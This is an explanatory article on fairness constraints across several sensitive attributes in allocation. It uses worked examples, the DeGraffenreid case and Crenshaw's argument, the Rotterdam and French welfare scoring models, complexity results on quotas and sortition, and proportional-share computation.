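# Fairness constraints on several sensitive attributes at once in allocation systems

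## Background: allocation by group, and how combined groups are missed

An allocation system gives out a limited number of places, such as university seats, jobs, public flats or seats in an assembly, among a larger number of applicants. Most systems order the applicants by something like an exam mark, a points score or a lottery number, and also have rules about groups. The institution's choice rule is the procedure it uses to select people, given the applicants, their order, the number of places and any rules about groups. If there are no rules about groups, the institution goes down the list until the places run out.

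Group rules exist because going down the list can leave some groups with few or no places. The rules apply to sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race, region or economic class on which the institution has to meet a fairness requirement. A floor is the minimum number of places a group may receive, and a cap is the maximum. Institutions often enforce a floor with reserved places, for which members of a named group have priority. Other requirements concern the selection rate, the fraction of a group's applicants who get a place. If 300 women apply to a university and 60 get in, their selection rate is 20%. As more women apply, a required rate of 20% gives them more places, while a floor of 60 stays the same.

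Everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women, forms a single-attribute group. People who share values on two or more attributes, such as low-income women from the north, form a combined group. A single-attribute constraint is a requirement on the number or rate of people selected from a single-attribute group, and a combined-group constraint is the same requirement for a combined group. Researchers often call these marginal and intersectional constraints, "marginal" because single-attribute totals appear in the margins of a table. Gohar and Cheng (2023) report in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* that most early research on group fairness dealt with one attribute at a time.

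### Twenty flats

Suppose a housing office has 20 flats and 100 applicants: 25 minority women, 25 minority men, 25 majority women and 25 majority men. The rules require that 10 flats go to women and 10 to men, and that 10 go to minority applicants and 10 to majority applicants. There are 50 women, 50 men, 50 minority applicants and 50 majority applicants, so the rules set a selection rate of 20% for each of these groups. The office gives 10 flats to minority men and 10 to majority women.

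| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 10 of 50 |
| Majority | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 10 of 50 |
| Total | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 100 |

Every total is right. An auditor who checked the allocation by gender would pass it, and so would an auditor who checked it by race. Yet 25 minority women applied and none of them got a flat. (Nor did any majority man, which the same two auditors would also miss.)

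Eleven splits of the flats among the four combinations satisfy the rules. If *x* flats go to minority women, then 10 − *x* must go to majority women to meet the women's total, 10 − *x* to minority men to meet the minority total, and the remaining *x* to majority men. The value of *x* can be any whole number from 0 to 10. The even split, with 5 flats for each combination, is one of the eleven, and the allocation in the table is another.

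Selection rates behave the same way, because the rate for women is the average of the rates for minority women and majority women, weighted by the number of applicants in each group. Here that is the average of 0% and 40%. Equal rates across the combined groups do guarantee equal rates for each attribute, so an office that selected 20% of every combined group would also select 20% of women, men, minority applicants and majority applicants.

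This can happen without anyone at the office intending it. If minority men and majority women happen to hold the top 20 scores, an official who goes down the list will produce this table and have no reason to look again, since the list already satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call passing single-attribute checks while failing a combined group "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Gohar and Cheng cite a real case, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The gaps in accuracy were wider for Black women than the gaps by race or by gender alone.

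### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

This concern predates allocation software. In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers over layoffs at GM's assembly plant in St. Louis. GM's agreement with the union required layoffs by seniority, "last hired, first fired". The women alleged that this rule carried forward the effects of GM's earlier race and sex discrimination, in breach of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination. They wanted to sue on behalf of Black women as a class.

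The figures come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal judgment in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 GM, citing state laws that limited women's working hours, kept women off the assembly line except where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. Some women worked in the "cushion room", where the plant made seats and upholstery, but none was Black. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. GM hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. It laid off everyone hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

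The seniority rule used hire dates and did not mention race or sex. No Black woman in production could have had an early enough date, because GM had not hired Black women for production jobs in the earlier years.

The trial court ruled against the plaintiffs in 1976. It rejected the sex discrimination claim partly because GM had employed women, all of them white, before the Civil Rights Act took effect. The court reasoned that the seniority rule therefore could not be perpetuating women's exclusion. It thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another race case against GM, and dismissed it when the judge in that case refused. The plaintiffs had also objected to the merger, because their complaint was about race and sex together. The court found no precedent for treating Black women as a protected class. It thought that combining the two remedies would create a "super-remedy"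 that the drafters of the statutes had never intended, and it worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

On sex, the court did what the housing auditor does: it checked whether GM employed women, found that it did, and looked no further. It made no such finding on race, and the race claim failed on a question of case management. A common retelling is therefore only half right in saying the court reasoned that GM employed women and employed Black people, and so could not have discriminated against Black women.

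The appeal did not settle the matter. The Eighth Circuit said that it did not entirely accept the lower court's reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims on another ground. The Supreme Court had just held that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. The appeal judges sent the race claim back, and never had to decide whether Black women could sue as Black women. (Later courts did, with differing results.)

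### Crenshaw's argument and the statistical one

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality", made the case famous. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses it alongside two other employment cases in which the courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman wanted to represent all the women at the company. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not adequately represent white women. She could then use statistics only on Black women, who were so few that two promotions would have raised the number of Black women supervisors to what the court expected. In *Payne v. Travenol*, Black women proved race discrimination throughout a pharmaceutical plant, but the court awarded a remedy to them and not to the Black men.

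The courts thus treated Black women as too similar to other women to have their own claim in one case, and too different to share a claim with them in another. Crenshaw traced both results to what she called a "single-axis framework". Judges took white women's experience as the model of sex discrimination and Black men's as the model of race discrimination, and protected Black women only as far as they resembled one or the other. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injured person may have been hit from one direction, the other, or both at once. She added that Black women sometimes suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, which is more than the sum of race and sex discrimination. She also noted that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" make the same kind of compound claim, and she had found no court that rejected one for being compound.

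This is a larger claim than the 20 flats can illustrate. The flats show an empty cell in a table, which a combined-group constraint would fill. Crenshaw was writing about how employers, courts and political movements build their categories, and she denied that fitting Black women into an existing structure could solve the problem. GM's own figures support her. A regulator who had set a floor for Black women among the plant's new hires in 1973 might well have been satisfied with 137. By the middle of January 1974 they had all lost their jobs, under a rule that a hiring floor would not have changed.

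*Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split within AI research. In the narrow sense, intersectionality means measuring and equalising outcomes across subgroups, while in the broad sense it means examining power and social context in order to change them. The paper builds on the work of Kong, who objects that the narrow approach focuses on attributes such as race when the problem is racism, offers no principled way to choose which subgroups count, and leaves out all unfairness that is not about distribution.

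Fairness constraints on allocation belong on the narrow side. They are requirements on numbers and rates, so an outsider can check them. Kong's second objection still applies to them in full, because somebody has to decide which combinations of attributes get a constraint. An institution can also meet every constraint without changing the criteria behind its ranking.

### Welfare scores in the Netherlands and France

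Some allocation systems assign burdens. Several European welfare agencies, able to investigate only a few of their claimants, have chosen them by computer-generated score. The arithmetic is the same as for flats, except that a high selection rate is the bad outcome.

The best-known Dutch case is the childcare benefits scandal, exposed in 2019. The authorities wrongly pursued 26,000 families for fraud, and Vethman and colleagues write that the harm fell disproportionately on people with dual nationality. One of the ways officials chose parents to investigate was a machine learning model, since abandoned, which the Dutch data protection authority criticised for using nationality as an input. But the extent of the model's role in the scandal "remains unclear", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, a technical account by investigative journalists of their work on a different Dutch system.

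That system was Rotterdam's, for which the evidence is far better. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the city used a model from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud, and on average it investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. The journalists obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, the data behind it, which allowed them to run experiments. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged and compared the scores.

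Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists then changed many characteristics together, a "migrant mother" was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to reach the threshold.

Unlike the 20 flats, where the gaps by gender and by race are zero, Rotterdam's model had gaps on single attributes. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of a parent and 0.022 to that of a person without children, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the penalties for being a woman and for being a parent roughly added up, with no extra penalty for mothers. Checking one attribute at a time would have found each penalty but missed their combined size. The city's code included a script for such checks, covering gender, age, district and relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed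 that it had not used that script, but it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal tests found bias that it could not remove.

The five-to-one figure describes how the model treated altered records, some of which may match no living person. It is not a count of migrant mothers whom the city investigated. The model's 315 inputs did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth, according to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, so "migrant" here stands for things like language and neighbourhood. The data included only 52 people under 27; a representative sample would have had about 880. Because the city withheld the results of past investigations, Lighthouse Reports could not test whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias.

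The evidence in the French case so far consists mostly of allegations. The Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, has scored claimants since 2010 to decide whose files to check. Members of parliament who proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale repeated the campaigners' account of what raises a score, such as receiving the disability allowance, changing rent several times in a year, or being a single mother. The last of these combines two attributes, gender and family situation. However, the list gives only risk factors and does not include the rate at which the fund checked single mothers or anyone else.

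Fifteen organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. There are now 25, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). In their latest filing, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) and the other claimants allege both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule falls harder on a protected group. The fund says in its ethics committee's minutes that it excluded gender and nationality from the model at the outset, and offers this as evidence against direct discrimination (Cnaf, 2025). The exclusion does not rule out indirect discrimination, because a model with no gender input can still raise the scores of lone parents, most of whom are women.

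In the minutes, the fund also defends looking for overpayments, saying that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments by themselves, against 40% of overpayments. According to Cnaf (2026), the fund introduced a new model in January 2026 and published the source code, with the stated aim of limiting the risk of discrimination. That month, the claimants in the court case were expecting a public hearing in the spring and were asking the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

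## Why constraints multiply and conflict as attributes are added

The housing office with 20 flats had two attributes with two values each, so its combined groups fitted into a table of four cells. Real institutions often have more. A university, for example, might have to be fair across 2 genders, 5 races, 4 regions and 3 economic classes.

### Counting the groups

The university has 2 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 14 single-attribute groups. Every applicant also has one full combination of values, such as low-income Black woman from the north, and there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 of these. Partial combinations, such as "Black women" and "low-income northerners", leave some attributes open. Groups of every kind can be counted by giving each attribute one extra value, "any", which makes 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 360 groups. One of them has "any" for all four attributes and includes every applicant, so excluding it leaves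 359.

| Attributes specified | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| One | 14 |
| Two | 71 |
| Three | 154 |
| All four | 120 |
| Total | 359 |

Suppose the university now adds disability, with two values. The 14 becomes 16, but the 120 becomes 240 and the 359 becomes 1,079.

As attributes are added, combinations soon outnumber places. If the university has 100 places, at least 20 of the 120 full combinations will get none. If 1,000 people apply, the average combination has about eight applicants, but applicants are spread unevenly, so many combinations will have one or none. A proportional share for most combinations is then a fraction of a place, which the university has to round.

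The 14 totals, meanwhile, constrain the 120 cells very little. Suppose the university fixes the number of places for each single-attribute group. The number of men follows from the number of women and the total number of places, and the totals for the last race, region and class follow from the others in the same way. That leaves 11 independent equations: one for the total number of places, and 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 for the four attributes. With 120 unknowns, 109 numbers stay free. (The flats had four cells and three independent equations, and the one free number was *x*.) Fixing all 71 two-attribute totals as well would still leave 74 numbers free, and also fixing the 154 three-attribute totals would leave 24.

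The obvious response is to constrain the combinations directly. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) merges all the attributes into a single composite one, and allows extra values such as "Black Female" with constraints of their own. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls this approach insufficient, because the number of values grows exponentially and each has few people in the data. By contrast, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) compares the rate in each of *p* combined groups with the rate in one reference group, which takes 2(*p* − 1) inequalities, and describes this linear growth as tractable. For the university that means 238 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily. But *p* is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, so growth that is linear in *p* is still exponential in the number of attributes. Computing power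 also doesn't solve the shortage of people in each group, because someone still has to choose a floor for a combination with two applicants this year and perhaps none next year.

### What two totals imply about their overlap

Suppose an institution has *k* places, of which *a* go to women and *b* go to minority applicants. The number *x* of places that go to minority women then satisfies

max(0, *a* + *b* − *k*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

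The upper bound holds because minority women cannot outnumber either women or minority applicants. The lower bound holds because *a* + *b* counts each minority woman twice, so if the sum is larger than the number of places, the excess must come from this double counting. Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. With 20 flats and two totals of 10, they give the range from 0 to 10 found earlier. If 14 flats had to go to women and 12 to minority applicants, at least 6 would have to go to minority women.

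So two totals guarantee a place to at least one person who belongs to both groups only when they add up to more than the number of places. This is rare, because the groups that floors usually protect tend to be small, and it gets rarer with each added attribute. Three equal totals must each exceed two thirds of the places to guarantee a place to anyone in all three groups, and four must each exceed three quarters to do the same for all four.

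The bounds also show how rules begin to conflict. Say the office must give 14 of its 20 flats to women and 14 to minority applicants. The two quotas add up to 28, so at least 8 flats must go to minority women, who count toward both. The applicants are 50 majority women, 50 minority men, 50 majority men and 5 minority women. With 55 women and 55 minority applicants, the office could easily meet either rule alone, but it cannot meet both because there are fewer than 8 minority women.

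An official can find that conflict by subtraction. Three attributes can conflict in a way that no such arithmetic will find.

### Four candidates and three attributes

A panel has two places and four candidates. The rules require one woman and one man, one minority and one majority member, and one person from the north and one from the south.

| Candidate | Gender | Race | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
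| A | Woman | Minority | North |
| B | Woman | Majority | South |
| C | Man | Minority | South |
| D | Man | Majority | North |

All six possible pairs fail. A and B are both women, and C and D are both men. A and C are both minority candidates, and B and D are both majority candidates. A and D are both from the north, and B and C are both from the south.

Each pair breaks exactly one rule, so any two of the attributes can be balanced. A and D break only the rule on region, as do B and C. A and C break only the rule on race, and A and B break only the rule on gender.

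Suppose that the panel could take half of each person. Half of A and half of B make one woman, and the other five totals also come to exactly one. The totals are therefore consistent, and adding and subtracting them cannot reveal the conflict, which arises only because people cannot be divided. This is the only fractional solution. A shares her gender with B, her race with C and her region with D, so taking more than half of her means taking less than half of each of the others, and C and D then add up to less than one man. Taking less than half of her likewise gives more than one man.

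With two attributes and whole-number totals, if a selection that includes fractions of people can meet the rules, so can a selection of whole people. The proof places the candidates in a table with a row for each gender and a column for each race. If the selection includes a fraction of one person, it must include a fraction of someone else in the same row, because the row total is a whole number. For the same reason, it must also include a fraction of someone else in that second person's column. Alternating between rows and columns in this way eventually forms a loop. Raising the fraction for every second person on the loop and lowering the others by the same amount leaves every row and column total unchanged. This adjustment can continue until someone's fraction reaches 0 or 1, and repeating it on new loops eventually removes all the fractions. The argument fails with a third attribute,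 such as region, because a loop that preserves the gender and race totals may still shift places from north to south.

The failure depends on small numbers. If two people of each type applied for four places, the panel could take one of each type and meet every rule.

### Nested groups are easy to check

An institution that cannot find a valid selection needs to know whether none exists or whether it has not searched well enough. Trying every selection is out of the question, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 people from 100. Computer scientists regard a method as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. (Fair selection has quickly checkable solutions: given a list of selected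 people, anyone can count the women.)

Most experts think that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. He had recently lowered it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such problems must be, was refuted. He then raised it a point when a related conjecture turned out to be true.

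In *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) showed that the boundary for floors and caps depends on how the groups overlap. In their setting, a committee of fixed size is chosen from labelled candidates, with a floor and a cap on each label. Two groups are nested if one contains the other, as a region contains its towns. They are crossing if they overlap but neither contains the other, like women and northerners. A family of groups is laminar if any two are either nested or disjoint.

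For a single laminar family, the check takes time proportional to the number of candidates plus the number of groups. It works upwards from the smallest groups, finding the fewest and the most places each group could take. Suppose there are 20 places, and the north consists of two towns with plenty of applicants. One town has a floor of 3 and a cap of 5, and the other has a floor of 2 and a cap of 4, so together they can take 5 to 9 places. The north as a whole has a floor of 8 and a cap of 12, which narrows its range to 8 or 9. The south has a floor of 6 and a cap of 10. The whole country can therefore take 14 to 19 places, so the 20 places cannot all be filled, even though the two regional caps add up to 22. Raising the second town's cap to 5 would make it possible to fill all 20.

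This works because the choice of people within the north affects the rest of the country only through the number of places the north takes. The ranges also have no gaps, so the official can carry only the lowest and highest numbers up to the next level and ignore how the towns reached them. Groups that cross can't be handled in this order, because selecting a woman from the north changes both the total for women and the total for the north, so neither group can be finished before the other.

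A single laminar family also makes it easy to find the valid selection with the highest total score. The institution goes down the list from highest score to lowest and accepts each person if it could still fill the remaining places within the rules. Bredereck and colleagues, building on work by Yokoi, show that this greedy method always finds the best selection, because the partial selections that can still lead to a valid committee form a matroid. In a matroid, every subset of an acceptable set is acceptable, and a smaller acceptable set can always grow by taking someone from a larger one. Accepting the highest-scoring person who fits the rules therefore never lowers the total score the institution can reach.

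### Two families need swaps, and three are NP-hard

Gender and race cross, and with crossing groups the greedy method can go badly wrong. Suppose the panel needs two people, one of each gender and one of each race, and the scores are 10 for a minority woman, 9 for a majority woman, 9 for a minority man and 1 for a majority man. The greedy method accepts the minority woman, after which only the majority man fits, for a total of 11. The majority woman and the minority man would have given 18. (Bredereck and colleagues compare such a total with the best one available without rules, here 19, and call the ratio the price of diversity.)

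Matroid intersection, an algorithm that dates from the work of Jack Edmonds, can still solve the case of two families. It also builds the selection one person at a time, but it may undo earlier choices through a chain of swaps. In the example, it starts with the minority woman. Adding the minority man would respect the gender rule but break the race rule, so she has to leave. Her departure makes room for the majority woman. The selection has grown from one person to two, and the total is 18.

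Bredereck and colleagues show that checking whether a valid committee exists takes time at most a constant multiple of *k*²*n*³*L*, for *n* candidates, *k* places and *L* labels. This is much slower than the check for one family, but still polynomial. Each chain alternates between repairing one family and repairing the other, and has no step for repairing a third.

Two laminar families cover more than two simple attributes. Countries, regions and towns form one family however many levels there are, so an institution can combine gender with a whole geographical hierarchy. It can also set floors for combined groups. Minority women are nested inside women, and minority men inside men, so all the gender-and-race combinations can join the gender family while race forms the other. With two attributes, an institution can therefore constrain every total and every combination and still check its rules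 quickly.

With three crossing attributes, the committee selection problem is NP-hard. Bredereck and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for solving it would also solve three-dimensional matching, which is already known to be NP-hard. For example, suppose an airline has *n* pilots, *n* co-pilots and *n* engineers, and a list of trios willing to fly together. The matching problem is to determine whether the airline can choose *n* trios from the list so that everyone flies exactly once.

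This becomes a committee problem if each trio on the list is a candidate with three attributes, whose values are the trio's pilot, co-pilot and engineer. The floor and the cap for every value are 1, and the committee size is *n*. A committee that obeys these rules contains each pilot, co-pilot and engineer exactly once, so it solves the airline's problem, and any solution to the airline's problem is a valid committee. The translation takes almost no time, so a polynomial-time method for choosing committees would also give one for choosing trios. The four candidates above are a small case with *n* = 2 and no solution.

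An algorithm can quickly check whether a given list of groups splits into one or two laminar families. Any two groups that cross must go into different families, so the task is like colouring a map with two colours. For three attributes with disjoint values, even recognising the structure is NP-hard. An institution that wrote its own rules will normally know their structure already, so the difficulty of recognising it matters mainly for rules that have accumulated over the years.

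The number of constraints is a poor guide to how hard it is to tell whether they can all be met. If the university replaced its 14 totals with a floor and a cap for each of the 120 full combinations, it could check the rules by addition, because no applicant belongs to more than one combination. Each floor must be no higher than the cap or the number of applicants in that combination. The floors must add up to no more than the number of places, and the most that each combination can take, which is the smaller of its cap and its number of applicants, must add up to at least the number of places. The 14 totals can make the problem hard because they overlap. Economists find much the same division between nested and crossing groups when they study stable matchings of applicants to institutions.

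### Floors alone, rules with gaps and logical rules

Using only floors, without caps, does not remove the difficulty. *DiRe Committee* (Relia, 2021) shows that the problem with floors alone can be solved in polynomial time for up to two attributes but is NP-hard for three or more, even if every floor is 1.

The floors are hard to meet because places are limited, so the institution has to look for people who fill several floors at once. Without that limit, it could meet them all by accepting everybody. If the university wanted at least one person from each of its 14 single-attribute groups, five people might be enough, one from each race, provided that people with the right combinations of attributes applied. But if every applicant differed from one common profile in a single attribute, it would need ten.

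Relia's proof uses the vertex cover problem. In a road network where exactly three roads meet at each junction, the problem is to decide whether guards at *k* junctions can cover every road, so that each road has a guard on at least one end. This is NP-hard. Relia turns each junction into a candidate, and each road into a group that contains the two candidates at its ends and has a floor of 1. Each candidate then belongs to three groups, and *k* candidates meet every floor exactly when guards at the corresponding junctions cover every road. Relia then adds dummy candidates to extend the result to larger numbers of attributes.

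*DiRe Committee* also covers minimum representation for groups of voters, such as requiring the committee to include at least one of each state's favourite candidates. One voter attribute is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Each voter belongs to only one state, but a candidate can be a favourite in several, so the groups of favourites can overlap.

Rules that leave gaps in the permitted numbers are harder to handle than floors and caps, which allow every number between two limits. For example, a university might want no student to be the only one from their school, and so require each school to send either nobody or at least three people. Bredereck and colleagues show that with rules of this kind, the problem is already NP-hard for two attributes. In their proof, each group on one attribute has three candidates and must send none or all of them, while each group on the other must send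 exactly one. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time if the groups form a single laminar family, though their algorithm takes longer.

Some rules link groups, such as a requirement that a committee with an industry economist must also have an academic one. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Committee Elections with Candidate Attribute Constraints*, study rules like this, which depend only on whether the committee includes anyone with a given label, not on how many. They give a polynomial-time method for cases where each candidate has at most one label and each label appears at most once in the rules. The method joins the rules into one formula, represents it as a tree and works upwards from the leaves. As with regions and towns, choices in one branch don't affect another.

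Without either condition, the problem is NP-hard, and even a single complicated rule can make it so. If each rule mentions at most two labels, a label can appear in up to two rules without making the problem NP-hard. This is little help to an institution with several attributes, because the first condition doesn't allow anyone to belong to two labelled groups. Zhou and colleagues find that having few labels in total does help.

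### When there are few combinations

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. In the airline problem, each attribute has as many values as there are places, and in Relia's construction, many groups have only two members. An attribute such as home district can have that many values or groups that small, but gender has few values, and their number does not grow when more people apply.

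People with the same combination of values are interchangeable under the rules, so the institution only has to decide how many people to take from each combination and can then accept the highest scorers in each. Bredereck and colleagues give the example of a research meeting with junior and senior participants from AI and economics, which has four combinations. A program that tries every possible set of four counts needs time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of candidates. It can also enforce rules with gaps, or rules that link one attribute to another. With 120 combinations, however, the exponent would be 120.

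An integer program does better. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. It has one unknown *z* for each combination, the number of people to take from it, and these conditions:

- each *z* is at least 0 and at most the number of applicants with that combination;
- all the *z* together add up to the number of places;
- for each group with a rule, the *z* of the combinations inside it add up to at least the floor and at most the cap.

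The program looks for the solution with the highest total score. The institution takes the best people in each combination first, so each further person from that combination adds no more than the one before, which keeps the scores manageable. The guarantee rests on a theorem that Hendrik Lenstra published in 1983. The running time may rise very steeply with the number of whole-number unknowns, but only polynomially with the rest of the input. The university would have 120 unknowns however many people applied.

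*Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (Mahabadi, Narayanan and Sivashankar, 2026) shows how steeply a bound on running time can rise as groups are added. Its algorithm chooses *k* items that differ from one another as much as possible, with floors and caps on *m* overlapping groups. It meets every constraint exactly and comes within a factor of six of the best possible spread. The running time is polynomial in the number of items, but the bound also includes a factor of 2^(2^*x*), where *x* is roughly *m*². With 14 groups, no computer could carry out that many steps. However, the bound is for the worst possible input and doesn't predict how long a typical case will take.

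For typical cases, the best evidence comes from citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen panel of residents discusses a public question. Organisers invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, using quotas that set minimum and maximum numbers for attributes such as gender, age, education and region. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) notes that a medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, and that deciding whether a valid panel exists is NP-hard with only three attributes. The paper aims to go beyond finding a valid panel and draw one at random, with every valid panel equally likely.

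The algorithm goes through the volunteers one at a time. For each running tally of women, northerners, graduates and so on, it counts the ways to complete a valid panel from the volunteers still to come. Done naively, for a panel of 30 with 20 quotas, this would take something like 3 × 10²⁹ steps. de Azevedo and Gölz cut the work down by exploiting the structure of real cases:

- They sort the volunteers by an attribute with many values, typically region. The program can then finish one region before starting the next, and has to remember only one regional tally at a time.
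- They run the count on a few attributes first and discard any tally that already has no valid completion. Most tallies fail at this stage, partly because organisers often set floors and caps close together around the census figures.
- If some quotas are still too many for the count, the program draws panels that satisfy the others and rejects each one until a panel happens to satisfy them all.

The program succeeded on 78 of 86 real selection problems, and the eight failures had unusually many quotas. Treating identical people as interchangeable was not enough by itself, because few volunteers are entirely identical when there are many quotas. The same problem can affect the integer program. Once most combinations contain a single person, using one unknown per combination instead of one per person barely reduces the number of unknowns.

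Relia found a similar gap between theory and practice. A search program that used some shortcuts found the best valid committee in under two minutes for every real dataset in the study but for only 63% of the artificial ones.

The calculation may also have to be repeated after the selection, because panel members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proves that choosing replacements from a reserve list is NP-hard as well. If the quotas leave no slack, the replacements must have the same total for every attribute as the people who left, which is the original problem with a smaller panel and fewer people to choose from.

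## Proportional shares across several attributes

Even when an institution can meet all its rules, the rules may allow many different allocations. The office with 20 flats could give minority women anywhere from 0 to 10 of them and still meet every total. The usual solution is to give each group a proportional share, but "proportional" can mean several things when people belong to more than one group.

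Suppose the office again has 20 flats and 100 applicants, now with different numbers in the four combined groups.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Majority | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The least strict form of proportionality requires a proportional total only for each group defined by a single attribute. Women and men get 10 flats each, minority applicants get 8 and majority applicants get 12, but minority women could still get anywhere from 0 to 8. A stricter form also requires a proportional number for every combined group, here enough flats for a fifth of its applicants: 2 for minority women, 6 for minority men, 8 for majority women and 4 for majority men.

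Often, though, a law or policy has already fixed totals that aren't proportional to the number of applicants in each group. Suppose the office must split 20 flats equally between minority and majority applicants, and also equally between women and men. It must then select 25% of minority applicants and 16.7% of majority applicants. If it used those two rates for women and men alike, women would get only 9.2 flats instead of 10.

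The fair share meets the fixed totals and otherwise keeps the pattern of the applicant table. It gives about 2.9 flats to minority women, 7.1 to minority men, 7.1 to majority women and 2.9 to majority men, which round to 3, 7, 7 and 3.

### Computing the fair share

Each attribute value has one multiplier. For a combined group with *n* applicants,

fair share = *n* × (multiplier for its race) × (multiplier for its gender),

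and each further attribute adds one more multiplier to the product. In the example, multipliers of 0.290 for minority applicants, 0.178 for majority applicants, 1 for women and 0.816 for men meet all four totals. Minority men, for instance, get 30 × 0.290 × 0.816, or about 7.1. Women need a larger multiplier than men, although equal numbers applied, because the extra flats for minority applicants go mostly to men.

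The office finds the multipliers by scaling the rows and columns in turn. It first scales each race to its total of 10, which changes the gender totals. It then scales each gender to 10, which moves the race totals away from 10 again, but by less.

| Step | Minority women | Minority men | Majority women | Majority men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Scale each race to 10 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
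| Scale each gender to 10 | 2.73 | 6.92 | 7.27 | 3.08 |
| Scale each race to 10 | 2.83 | 7.17 | 7.03 | 2.97 |
| Scale each gender to 10 | 2.87 | 7.07 | 7.13 | 2.93 |
| Limit | 2.90 | 7.10 | 7.10 | 2.90 |

With three attributes, the office would cycle through race, gender and region. Engineers used this procedure for telephone traffic in the 1930s, and statisticians soon afterwards used it to adjust survey tables to known census totals.

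The fair share preserves the association between the attributes. There are two women for every man among the majority applicants and one woman for every three men among the minority applicants, so the ratio of women to men is six times as high in the majority group. It is also six times as high among the people who get flats (7.1 women to 2.9 men in the majority group, against 2.9 to 7.1 in the minority group), because the multipliers cancel. If minority women are rare among applicants because the office has discouraged them from applying, the fair share carries the effect of that discouragement into the allocation.

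If every combined group has at least one applicant, and the totals for each attribute add up to the number of places, there is exactly one fair share. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024) note in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems* that it solves a convex optimisation problem. Of all the tables with the right totals, it minimises the sum of *x* log(*x*/*n*) over the combined groups, where *x* is a group's number of places and *n* is its number of applicants.

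The formula can give a group more places than it has people. In the previous section's example of two quotas of 14, the fair share for the 5 minority women is 8.4 flats. This matters less in an election, because the cells of the table contain votes, which far outnumber the seats, though a party can still run out of candidates. An institution that selects applicants needs a cap on each cell, which Cembrano and colleagues' version of the method allows.

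### Residents, applicants or qualified applicants

So far the baseline, the population whose makeup the shares follow, has been the applicants. The office could also use the city's residents, or only the applicants who meet its conditions. Suppose each of the four combinations of gender and race makes up a quarter of the residents, and 49 of the 100 applicants meet the conditions. The totals stay at 10 for each gender and each race.

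| Baseline | Size of the four groups | Fair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Applicants | 10, 30, 40, 20 | 2.9, 7.1, 7.1, 2.9 |
| Qualified applicants | 9, 12, 16, 12 | 4.3, 5.7, 5.7, 4.3 |

(The groups are in the same order as before: minority women, minority men, majority women, majority men.)

Minority women are due 5, 3 or 4 flats, depending on whether their share is based on residents, applicants or qualified applicants. Rules about totals don't specify which group to count. Counting residents includes people who don't want a flat, while counting applicants penalises groups that have given up on applying. Counting qualified applicants makes the share depend on how qualifications are set, and these may carry the effects of earlier exclusion. At General Motors, if "qualified" had meant hired early enough to survive the layoffs, the baseline would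 have included one Black woman, the janitor.

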